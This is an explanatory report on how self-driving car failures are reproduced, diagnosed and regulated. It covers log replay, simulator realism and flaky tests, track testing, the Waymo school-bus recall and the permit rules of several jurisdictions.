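After a test car brakes late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, engineers want to repeat the event to find out why the car was late and, once they have changed the software, whether the change worked. They can't rerun it on a public road as they would a laboratory experiment, because the van and the pedestrian have left and the sun has moved.

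Repeating the event can mean recreating the scene, with every person and vehicle in the same place and moving in the same way. It can also mean giving the software the same camera images and laser readings as before. Or it can mean getting the same statistical outcome, so that if the car braked late in 1% of such encounters last month, it brakes late in about 1% of them this month.

The same scene never occurs twice on an open road. Replaying a recording gives the software the same input, but only until the car does something different, because the recording no longer matches what the car would sense. How often each outcome occurs is repeatable in principle, as long as the software, traffic and weather stay much the same, but measuring it takes many encounters.

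### Replaying a recorded drive

Log replay means running software again on sensor data recorded during a real drive. The car stores every camera image, lidar scan and radar reading with the time it arrived, along with the car's position and speed. To study a moment when a pedestrian appeared, an engineer starts the replay several seconds earlier, because the software tracks objects over time and needs some history. A computer feeds the recorded data to the software in the original order and at the original intervals. The software labels the objects, predicts their paths and issues braking and steering commands, which the engineer compares with those issued during the drive.

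The software's commands don't change the recorded data. When the software tells the car to brake, the next image is still the one the camera took that day, from wherever the car was then.

Replaying recorded images is enough to answer many questions about perception. For example, it can show that new software labels a pedestrian in 0.3 seconds when the old version took 0.8 seconds on the same images, without a model of how people behave. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash could show when the new software recognized Elaine Herzberg and when it would have started to brake. But it couldn't show how the drive would have ended, because every image after that point came from a car that hadn't braked.

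### Where the recording stops matching

Suppose the recorded car approached the van at a steady 10 m/s, and the new software detects the pedestrian earlier and brakes gently at 2 m/s². The car should be 1 metre behind its recorded position after one second and 4 metres behind after two. By then it should have slowed to 6 m/s, but the images still show the van approaching at 10 m/s. If the software relies on its own calculated speed, it will calculate that the parked van is reversing towards it at 4 m/s. It may then brake hard because of an error the replay introduced.

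Steering also changes what the car can see. A car one metre further left would see around the van sooner, but the recording has no data about what was behind the van at that moment.

When a drive is replayed with new software, the recorded people don't react to it. If a pedestrian originally stopped because the car kept coming, she will stop in the replay too, even if the new software has slowed down to let her cross. The driver behind will also keep to his original speed. For this reason, Waymo modelled other road users' reactions when it estimated how many collisions its operators had prevented.

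Log replay is therefore most reliable for changes that barely affect how the car drives. If an engineer changes how the car brakes, the replayed data stay valid for perhaps a second after the new braking starts.

### Letting the scene react

Reactive simulation uses a recording only up to a certain point, then calculates what happens next. TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* describes how Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, rewinds a recorded drive to a chosen moment and copies that moment into its simulator. The simulator then calculates what the sensors would pick up, moves the truck according to the software's commands and makes the other vehicles respond. Each run covers only about 20 seconds, because no simulator can reproduce complex traffic for long.

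Each of these calculations adds an assumption. In *Simulator realism*, Waabi's founder Urtasun (2025) lists possible errors in how a simulator reproduces other road users' behaviour, sensor data, the on-board computer's delays and the truck's mechanics, such as its gear shifts. She notes that these errors can compound over time.

To measure the total error, Waabi reconstructs a real drive, runs the same software release in the reconstruction and compares the truck's two paths:

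Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports that its simulator scored 99.7% in the company's own measurements. TTNews quotes Urtasun as saying this means that when a truck advances 30 metres, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driverless-car company Wayve, called it a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

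Pairing real and simulated runs is still better than comparing overall statistics, such as the number of hard stops. As Urtasun points out, the simulated truck might brake because it wrongly detects pedestrians, and the real one because it wrongly detects scraps of tyre. The totals would match even though the simulator got both situations wrong.

But a high score is easier to get on a highway than it sounds. If the error is measured against the distance travelled, as Urtasun's explanation suggests, a simulator that just kept the truck in its lane at constant speed would score over 99% whenever the real truck's average speed was within 1% of that speed. The direction of the error also matters. At 30 m/s a truck covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, so an error of 0.3% could grow to about 2 metres. An error of that size is usually harmless along the lane, but sideways it would put the truck partly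 in the next lane.

Waabi describes the 99.7% as an average, and averages can hide rare failures. If 999 runs scored 99.8% and one scored zero, the average would still be 99.7%. The five examples in Urtasun's post score between 99.0% and 99.8%, but all show routine manoeuvres such as changing lanes, taking an exit or letting others merge.

Even with better measurement, the paired runs show only how well the simulator reproduces what a given release did on the road. If a new release brakes earlier, there is no real drive to compare it with. Close matches in the paired runs make the simulator's prediction for the new release more credible, but it is still an extrapolation.

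### Identical runs, different results

Even when engineers simulate everything, they may not get the same result twice. The golf-cart team's simulator had this problem because of its timing, and the problem is common.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues studied CARLA, a free driving simulator built on a video-game engine, in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction and repeated each test 1,000 times. In their initial trials, 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical, but three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, someone who ran 100 repeats would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

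The largest deviation, 59 centimetres, occurred in a test where a car hit a pedestrian. Positions stayed within 1 centimetre only before a collision, and only if the computer was running at no more than about 75% of its capacity. The team therefore suggests ending a test when a collision occurs. That is reasonable for checking whether a car avoids crashes, but it would have ruled out studying the Cruise collision in San Francisco, where the dragging began after the first impact.

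One cause is parallel processing. A computer splits the work among many processors, and the order in which they finish can depend on what else is running. The order matters because computers round after each step. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit.

Another cause is the physics engine, which moves the scene forward in small time steps. Game engines often base the length of each step on how long the previous image took to draw. This keeps a game smooth but can make a car's path differ slightly from run to run. Chance and colleagues fixed the step at 0.05 seconds and still found deviations.

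A small deviation can change who reaches a junction first. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in the CARLA simulator, with the same trained driving network throughout. In 40 of the scenarios (31%), the number of violations, such as collisions or missed red lights, varied between runs. At one four-way stop, the test car sometimes passed safely and sometimes hit an oncoming car. In other runs it got stuck facing that car, and in one of these it then tried to continue and hit both the car and a motorcyclist.

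Some of this variation came from a software bug rather than the driving. In the least stable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA counted anywhere from zero to five collisions.

The same team found no variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, so a driving simulator can be repeatable. But those scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists, and a different network drove the car. The team also used an old release of CARLA, and says that the latest one is claimed to be more consistent. All these results come from simulators that anyone can download. Developers' private simulators may well be more repeatable, but outsiders can't check.

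### Checking that a change has broken nothing

Engineers use regression testing to check that a software change hasn't broken something that used to work. They run the same collection of tests after every change, and if a test that passed yesterday fails today, they first suspect the change. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, as crucial for this kind of testing.

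Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it can both pass and fail with nothing changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens in five combinations of simulator and driving software. From 1% to 74% of tests flipped between pass and fail, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. In one test, the car avoided a cyclist ahead on one run and hit the cyclist on another.

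Even the low end of that range is a nuisance. If a company runs 200 tests and each has a 1% chance of a false failure, all of them pass only 13% of the time. *SensoDat* (2024) points out that such failures can block an automated release process without revealing any bug in the driving software.

Rerunning a failed test until it passes can hide a real fault. If engineers accept one pass in three attempts, a fault that causes a crash in half of all runs will get through seven times out of eight. Discarding flaky tests, whose results change from run to run, is also risky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky, which is fine for a research dataset. But a company deciding on a release would probably lose some of its most informative tests, because a result is most likely to flip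 when a few centimetres separate a near miss from a collision.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses running tests in two simulators and trusting a result more when both produce it. This should filter out some random errors, but both simulators may share a wrong assumption about, say, wet roads.

It is sounder to treat each test as an estimate of a probability. If a failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each encounter, the chance of *n* clean repeats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 100 clean repeats is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, testers need ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or about 299, repeats. The rule of three gives 3/0.01 = 300.

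| Share of runs that fail | Chance of 3 clean runs | Chance of 10 clean runs | Chance of 100 clean runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | Practically 0% | 5 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

A car on public roads that twice a week meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van would need nearly three years to collect 299 encounters. A large fleet would reach that number much faster, but the encounters would all be different, and the software might change before the count was complete.

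Comparing two versions of the software takes even more runs. Suppose the old version fails in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%. Engineers need about 2,300 runs of each version to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). At five minutes a run, roughly the length of the CARLA scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues used, one computer would take eight days per version to test a single scene. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that testers can test only a small fraction of the possible scenes, especially if they have to repeat each one.

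As a partial remedy, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to spot flaky tests from a single run, so that engineers could rerun only those tests. In three set-ups, the classifiers scored between 82% and 96% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

### Rebuilding the scene on a track

Engineers can also use the recorded positions and speeds to restage the encounter on a closed site, as Thatcham Research did for the Tempe crash. How closely they can repeat it depends a lot on the equipment.

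In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) staged encounters at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site in Ann Arbor. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on motorized platforms low enough for a real car to drive over. Each platform used precise satellite positioning from the test car to adjust its movement, so that every encounter began at the planned distance and relative speed. After that, the dummy followed its script whatever the car did.

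A Tesla Model 3 running the company's "Full Self-Driving" software passed all ten of these tests, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The team presents this as a demonstration that the method works. Ten runs can show little more than that, because a car that fails one such test in ten on average would still have a 35% chance of passing all ten.

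A rebuilt scene may also lack the detail that caused the fault. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality*, written by two Michigan researchers in 2019, mentions that a tree's shadow can confuse a car's sensors and that a radar reflection off a manhole cover can look like a truck. If engineers rebuild the junction without the manhole cover, the car will drive through without trouble, and they may wrongly think they have fixed the fault.

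### Real cars among virtual traffic

Mixed-reality testing puts a real car on a real track but simulates the other road users. In the Mcity system that IEEE Spectrum describes, the test car broadcasts its position, speed and heading ten times a second. A traffic simulator adds a virtual copy of the car to its simulated streets and sends back the positions of the virtual vehicles around it. Testers can have a virtual driver run a red light just as the real car enters the junction, without risking a real collision, then repeat the test with the driver arriving slightly later.

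The repeats still aren't exact. At 10 m/s, a car moves a metre between messages, and the developers had to correct small errors in its satellite position. When the car stopped, they had to lock its virtual copy in place to keep it from drifting.

A more important difference between systems is whether they test the car's perception. Liu and colleagues bypassed it in their mixed-reality laps by giving the driving software the exact positions of the virtual vehicles. Such a test checks the software's decisions and the real brakes, but it could not have exposed the changing labels that contributed to Herzberg's death. Waabi instead alters the truck's live camera and lidar data within milliseconds, according to Urtasun (2025) in *The ultimate driving test for AI*. In principle, this tests the whole system. Urtasun reasonably argues that staged track tests are hard to reproduce because people have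 to coordinate them by hand. However, her post gives no figures for how closely the altered data match what real objects would produce.

The Michigan team also tries to reproduce the statistics of ordinary driving. Its simulated traffic around Mcity had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The team had used the same five years of records to set how often its simulated drivers fail to notice something, so the match shows that the tuning worked. Predicting the crash rate of a city whose records the team had not used would be a much better test.

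Crashes are too rare to study efficiently, so Mcity's researchers make dangerous manoeuvres far more common in simulation and then correct for the difference. If simulated drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as real ones, each crash that results counts as a thousandth of a crash. According to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), this approach can cut the required test miles by 99.99%, which would reduce 100 million miles to 10,000. The correction depends on an accurate model of traffic. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate for those crashes will be half what it should be.

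Liu and colleagues applied the method to Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also tested it in 14 types of predefined encounter, running each case three times and counting it as failed if any run ended in a collision. Autoware passed six of the 14 types. It passed all 50 cases in which a person used a crosswalk but failed 26 of the 33 in which someone crossed elsewhere, as happened in Tempe. Three runs per case are enough to reveal the flaws of a system this weak, but they would miss most of the failures that matter in a mature one, because a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 97% chance of not appearing in three.

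In the simulated laps, Autoware also sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout, but only if another car edged in at one particular position relative to it. The team reported the bug and Autoware's developers fixed it. On a public road, the team would have had a recording of one stalled car, but they couldn't have reliably repeated the failure because they had no way to put the other driver back in the same position.

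## Why is it hard to find the fault behind a failure on the road?

Engineers can see from a recording, or even a perfect rerun, that a car braked late for a pedestrian, but not which part of the system caused the delay. Several components process information about the pedestrian in turn, and each relies on the output of the one before. An early mistake can therefore pass through later components that all work as designed, and go unnoticed until the car fails to slow down.

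### Working backwards from a late stop

In the example of the pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, engineers usually start at the end of the chain, comparing the time of the brake command with the time the car began to slow. If the command came early enough, the fault is in the brakes or in the wiring and computers that carry commands to them. If it came late, the engineers check the planned motion, then the path the software predicted for the pedestrian, then the label it gave her, and finally the raw images and laser readings. The table shows four ways the same late stop can happen.

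| Sensor data | Label | Predicted path | Plan | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens hides her | None | None | Keep going | Sensing |
| She is clearly visible | Part of the van | None | Keep going | Classification |
| She is clearly visible | Person | Waits beside the van | Keep going | Prediction |
| She is clearly visible | Person | Walks into the lane | Keep going | Planning |

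The planner chose to keep going in every row, but given the information it had, this was a bad choice only in the last row. Uber's planner in Tempe also relied on bad predictions, because the software kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

The earliest error in the events leading to a failure isn't necessarily the fault behind it. Classifiers will always make some mistakes, and a good planner allows for brief ones, for example by slowing down near parked vans. Whether a half-second delay in labelling a person counts as a fault depends on what the classifier was supposed to achieve, and learned components often have no exact specification.

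Sometimes every component meets its own target and the car still fails. Suppose one team promises that the car will recognize a pedestrian and start braking within 0.5 seconds, while the team that sets the car's speed assumes 0.3. In the van example, where the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the extra 0.2 seconds lengthens the stopping distance from 10.1 metres to 12.1, and the car hits her at walking pace. Both teams can show that their own component passed its tests.

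### Correcting one step at a time

Engineers can test whether one step caused a failure by correcting its output and rerunning the later steps. They might replay the drive, change the label to "person" from the first frame in which the pedestrian is visible, and see when the brake command comes. If it now comes in time, the failure depended on the wrong label. This method works best for checking when braking starts, because after that the recording soon stops matching what the car would have sensed.

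Correcting one error at a time to see whether the failure still happens can be confusing when there is more than one error. If the failure required two errors together, correcting either one prevents it, so two engineers can each identify a different error as a cause and both be right. If either error was enough on its own, correcting just one changes nothing, and an engineer who tries them separately may wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

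In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that automates part of this work. It reads the messages passed between the modules of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in recordings of simulated crashes. It discards moments unrelated to the crash, then looks for the events that caused it. The team tested the tool on more than 1,200 crashes from versions of Apollo in which they had planted faults. It correctly identified the causal events in about 96% of crashes triggered by prediction errors and 86% of those triggered by planning errors.

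Researchers can plant faults in a system to check whether a diagnostic tool finds the right one, but planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones. A real failure may come from a mismatch between two components that each seem fine.

### What a million miles of takeovers showed

Companies that test in California have to report disengagements and describe their causes. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), by Subho Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois, used language-processing software to sort these descriptions by type of fault. It covered 5,328 disengagements by 144 vehicles over about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2016. It attributed 64% of them to the machine-learning system, which included both perception and driving decisions, and most of the rest to faults in the computing system, such as software that hung or hardware that failed.

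These shares are out of date, since developers have replaced most of the software involved. The study also depended on what each company chose to write. A short note such as "incorrect prediction" gives the step at which somebody noticed an error, but a bad label may have caused the wrong prediction. If the safety driver took over as a precaution, there may have been no fault.

### Making way for the bus

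Waymo's failures around school buses show how much harder it can be to find the fault on real roads. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, and stopped beside such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17.

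By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Atlanta schools reported six since May, with no injuries, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

Waymo traced the behaviour to a conflict between two parts of its software. One part keeps cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, and had been there for some time without causing the problem. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to get out of the way.

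A change to prediction triggered this failure, and the planner, the last component to go wrong, moved the car. But the older rule about priority vehicles was already flawed, because it didn't reliably put waiting for a school bus ahead of making way for one. The new predictions may even have been better on average, in which case improving one component exposed a flaw in another.

After Waymo's fix, a car no longer puts making way for another vehicle above staying stopped for a school bus. This rule was probably the right thing to change, since predictions will sometimes be wrong whatever engineers do. Reversing the August change would also have stopped the behaviour, but it would have left the flawed rule in place, where a later update could have triggered it again.

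Waymo found this mechanism fairly quickly. Its monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, and engineers identified the conflict in October. On October 30 a safety committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule. The company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall on December 10, listing 12 related citations and no collisions.

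### Signs of another cause

This conflict may not have explained all of the incidents. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's more cautious claim that the software issue "contributed to" them. Waymo's engineers also found the conflict while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing stopped buses, which implies that some cars were already passing them before the rate rose.

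The dates support the same conclusion. Atlanta's count starts in May, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the earliest Austin videos to the first week of classes in August. Both came before the wide release of the new prediction software in mid-September. Neither outlet dates every case, so it's unclear how many happened too early for the August change to have caused them.

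The cars also didn't all make the same mistake. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some that stopped briefly and then drove around the bus, which fits Waymo's explanation. Others drove past the first stop arm and then halted abruptly alongside the bus. Those cars seem more likely to have recognized the bus or its signals too late, though a viewer can't rule out other explanations from video alone.

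The violations continued. Austin ISD, the school district, says that five of the 19 Austin cases came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured it that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the company needed until November 17 to update every car. The later violations are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin lists violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, and federal investigators mention another on January 14. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes the video from December 19, in which a car slows down but apparently never stops while an adult and a child cross in front of it. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's count had risen to nine by late January.

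That makes at least five violations in Austin in about eight weeks, including the winter holiday. The district had counted 1.5 a week in the autumn. So Waymo's claim of a "material improvement" is plausible, and so is the district's complaint that the problem persisted. Waymo also said it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Its engineers were apparently checking how well the cars recognized the buses' signals. Poor recognition is a possible cause that the recall report doesn't mention.

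An assistant chief of the district's police, Travis Pickford, pointed out that about 98% of the drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not get a second one. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is a little unfair, because its whole fleet counts as one driver and meets far more buses than any one person does. But a person who gets a ticket can remember to stop next time, even if nobody knows why he didn't stop before. Waymo's cars will repeat the mistake until engineers find and remove the cause.

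### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violation on January 12 involved a different kind of error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On a clear morning, a bus was picking up children on a street with two lanes in each direction and a center turn lane. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus.

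The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody was hit.

The worker's answer was wrong, but it is too early to blame human error because the NTSB has not yet said what the worker could see. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still image or a poor video connection could have made them look inactive. The worker may also have seen four other drivers go past as if nothing were wrong.

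The software's role also needs explaining. The car had stopped, so the system had treated the bus as a reason to wait. Yet it needed outside help with a bus that had two stop arms extended in broad daylight, and it then accepted a one-word answer that the stop arms contradicted. Depending on the cause, the remedy could be better video, a clearer question, more training, or a rule that a car stays put for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that the car was moving to get out of the bus's way, so the November fix may have been irrelevant here.

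In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on December 3, 2025, NHTSA had already asked what role remote staff played around school buses and what criteria they or the software used to let a car proceed. NTSB has established the order of events on January 12 but not the probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

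### "Most" of how many?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a company's fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

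A fix can work fairly well and still be followed by most of the incidents, so NHTSA's statement doesn't show that this one failed. The faulty software was widely released in mid-September, and the update was completed about nine weeks later, on November 17. If NHTSA's count runs up to November 2026, the period after the fix contains roughly 35 school weeks. If the cars passed ten buses a week before the fix and three a week afterwards, there would be 90 incidents before it and 105 after it, even though the fix cut the weekly rate by 70%.

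Waymo's reply changes this calculation, though not entirely in the company's favour. If the incidents stopped in mid-March along with the citations, all the later ones fell within about 14 school weeks. Those weeks could contain more incidents than the nine weeks before the fix only if the weekly rate stayed above 9/14, or 64%, of its earlier level. The November fix would then have prevented at most about a third of the incidents, and most of the reduction would have come from whatever Waymo did afterwards.

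Neither estimate is reliable, because citations cover only some of the incidents and the fleet may have met more buses each week as it grew. Better estimates would need the actual counts, but NHTSA marked the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small website whose writers read the agency's filing.

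The conflict over priority vehicles is reasonably well established as one cause, although the explanation comes from Waymo. A remote worker's wrong answer preceded at least one violation. It is still unknown how many of the other later incidents involved remote staff, or whether the rest came from an incomplete fix, a separate perception fault or a problem introduced in a newer release. NHTSA opened the query partly to find out, and has not concluded that the fix failed.

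### When there are no steps to inspect

Waymo's engineers could find the conflict because their software produces intermediate results. At some point it must have detected that the car was impeding another vehicle, and an engineer could look for that result in the log. NHTSA also relied on such results in its information request. It asked for video synchronized with the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, and for further views of perception and planning wherever these didn't fully explain the car's actions.

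A single end-to-end network may not produce a readable record of what it detected, because none of its intermediate numbers has to represent "school bus" or "the car is in the way". If a car that uses one drives past a school bus's stop arm, engineers can't easily tell whether the network missed the arm, mistook it for an ordinary sign, or detected it but gave it too little weight.

Developers can train the network to output a list of objects alongside its steering commands. This helps, but the list may not reflect what determined the steering. For example, a screen could show an outlined school bus while the part of the network that steers responds to the gap beside it.

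Engineers can also edit the recorded images. If they erase the stop arm and the network's commands stay the same, the arm probably had little influence on that decision. If they paint the bus white and the car no longer stops, the network may have learned to stop for large yellow objects. Each experiment shows only how the network responds to one change in one scene.

Repairs are also less certain with a single network. Waymo could change one priority and check that change. Engineers working on a single network would probably add examples of stopped buses to the training data, train it again and test whether the vehicle stops more often. They might succeed without learning what had been wrong, or whether the same weakness remains for, say, a bus with its lights partly hidden by a tree.

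Supporters of end-to-end systems can fairly point out that Waymo's fault arose where two components met. A network trained as a whole has fewer such interfaces, and no team can cause a fault in it by changing the prediction component alone. But it may learn other faults from its training examples. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and the district told FOX 7 Austin that it had issued more than 7,000 violations that school year. A network trained to imitate ordinary drivers would need examples carefully chosen to exclude such behaviour.

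### What recorders keep

Ordinary cars have event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data, such as speed, throttle and braking, from around the moment an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes abruptly. The data help investigators reconstruct a collision, but a Waymo that drove past a school bus without touching anything would not have triggered a recorder. The recorders also don't save what the driving software detected, correctly or not.

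PAS 1882, which the British Standards Institution published in 2021, sets requirements for collecting and managing data in automated-vehicle trials so that investigators can use it after an incident. Investigators can usually work out what happened from the car's speed, position, control mode and video, if these are recorded on a common clock. To explain why it happened, they also need the software's object labels, predictions and plans, its exact version, and any messages exchanged with remote staff.

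NHTSA asked Waymo for nearly all of this. For violations without a crash, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, including video of any remote assistance. It requested every related design change since March 2020. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the school district could count violations without relying on Waymo. Few other hazards have their own cameras. Even these videos show only what the cars did, and Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, still had to e-mail Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall.

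### What outsiders can't see

The public gets much less information about a crash than the regulator does. Under the federal crash-reporting order, a company can ask NHTSA to withhold the three items an outsider would most want when diagnosing the fault: the narrative of the crash, the version of the driving system, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain.

Tesla had its Cybercab crash narratives redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether the prototype that collided with an SUV in Austin failed to detect the SUV or misjudged its path, or whether the SUV's driver caused the collision. Without the software version, they also can't check whether similar crashes stopped after an update.

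Companies have serious reasons for keeping such details private. In a 2025 court case over federal crash records, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. Logs of predictions and plans would reveal more, since they show how a system is built and where it performs poorly. Early explanations can also be wrong, and a company may reasonably fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will quote its engineers' first guess. Privacy is a further concern in the school-bus cases, where the videos show children.

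These arguments are strong for raw logs and unedited video, much weaker for a plain description of what the vehicles did, and weakest for a count of events. A rival would learn almost nothing about Waymo's design from the number of times its cars passed a stopped bus.

A company can explain a fault without giving away its code, as Waymo did in its recall report. In a few sentences, Waymo described how a rule about making way for other vehicles conflicted with new predictions. Another developer whose cars make way for buses could read that and test its own software for the same conflict. Nobody outside Waymo and the federal agencies can yet run such a test for most of the violations that came after the fix.

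## Who may approve a trial, and what are bystanders owed?

A pedestrian can't inspect the software of a test car coming towards her, and if it hits her she may never learn why. She depends on someone with the authority to ask for evidence before the trial starts and to halt the trial if that evidence turns out to be wrong, but whether anyone does this depends largely on where she lives.

The table compares the main rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In the American states, companies must also send crash reports to NHTSA.

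| Place | Who approves | Safety case required? | What the company must report | Who can stop the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Yes, for every testing permit | Crashes, mileage, system failures, hard braking, stranded cars | The DMV, at once if a hazard is imminent |
| Arizona | Transportation department, on the company's own statement | No | Very little | Transportation department |
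| Texas | Department of Motor Vehicles, for commercial driverless transport only | No | Changes to its paperwork | The same department, after allowing time for a correction |
| Great Britain, with a safety driver | Nobody issues a general trial permit | Expected under a code of practice | No routine reports to a permit authority | Police, under ordinary traffic law |
| Great Britain, driverless pilot | Government agencies | Yes | Safety incidents, some within 24 hours | The government, through the conditions of its order |
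| Germany | Federal Motor Transport Authority | Not under that name | Whatever the permit requires | The same authority |
| China | Provincial or city authorities | A self-declaration, with a risk analysis | Serious crashes within 24 hours, plus periodic reports | The same authorities |

### What a developer has to show

California asks for the most evidence of the three American states. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's new rules on April 28. They apply to tests with and without a safety driver. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk of causing or worsening an injury, and support that argument with evidence on malfunctions, the limits of software that is working as designed, cybersecurity and daily operations.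 The department may consult outside experts. The company must also have tested the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages.

Before testing a car without a driver, a company must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver in the car. This is a weak test of safety because, by the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury would still be compatible with a rate as high as 60 injuries per million miles, nearly 80 times RAND's figure for human drivers. The threshold can exclude a system that fails every day, but the safety case has to show that a system which passes is safe enough.

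The reporting rules are more useful. Every month, companies must report their mileage and each time a test driver took over because of a relevant system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. Including those cases matters because such predictions depend on assumptions about how other people would react, as Waymo's study of its own operators showed. Companies must also report hard braking, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, which excludes a sudden stop for a pedestrian behind a van on a 25 mph street.

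A company must describe how it will prevent fatigue among remote drivers, and drivers of heavy test trucks have limits on their hours. Oddly, the rules set no equivalent requirement for someone supervising an ordinary test car from the driver's seat, as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe. A good safety case would still address that person's fatigue.

Arizona relies mostly on companies' own statements. ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, the state transportation department's online form, has a company affirm that its vehicles meet the law and that only trained people will operate or monitor them. The department says it will contact the company within 24 to 48 hours. Tesla submitted such a self-certification on September 19, 2025, and got approval to test with safety drivers, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025).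 For driving without anyone at the wheel, Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* also requires a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that the car can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails.

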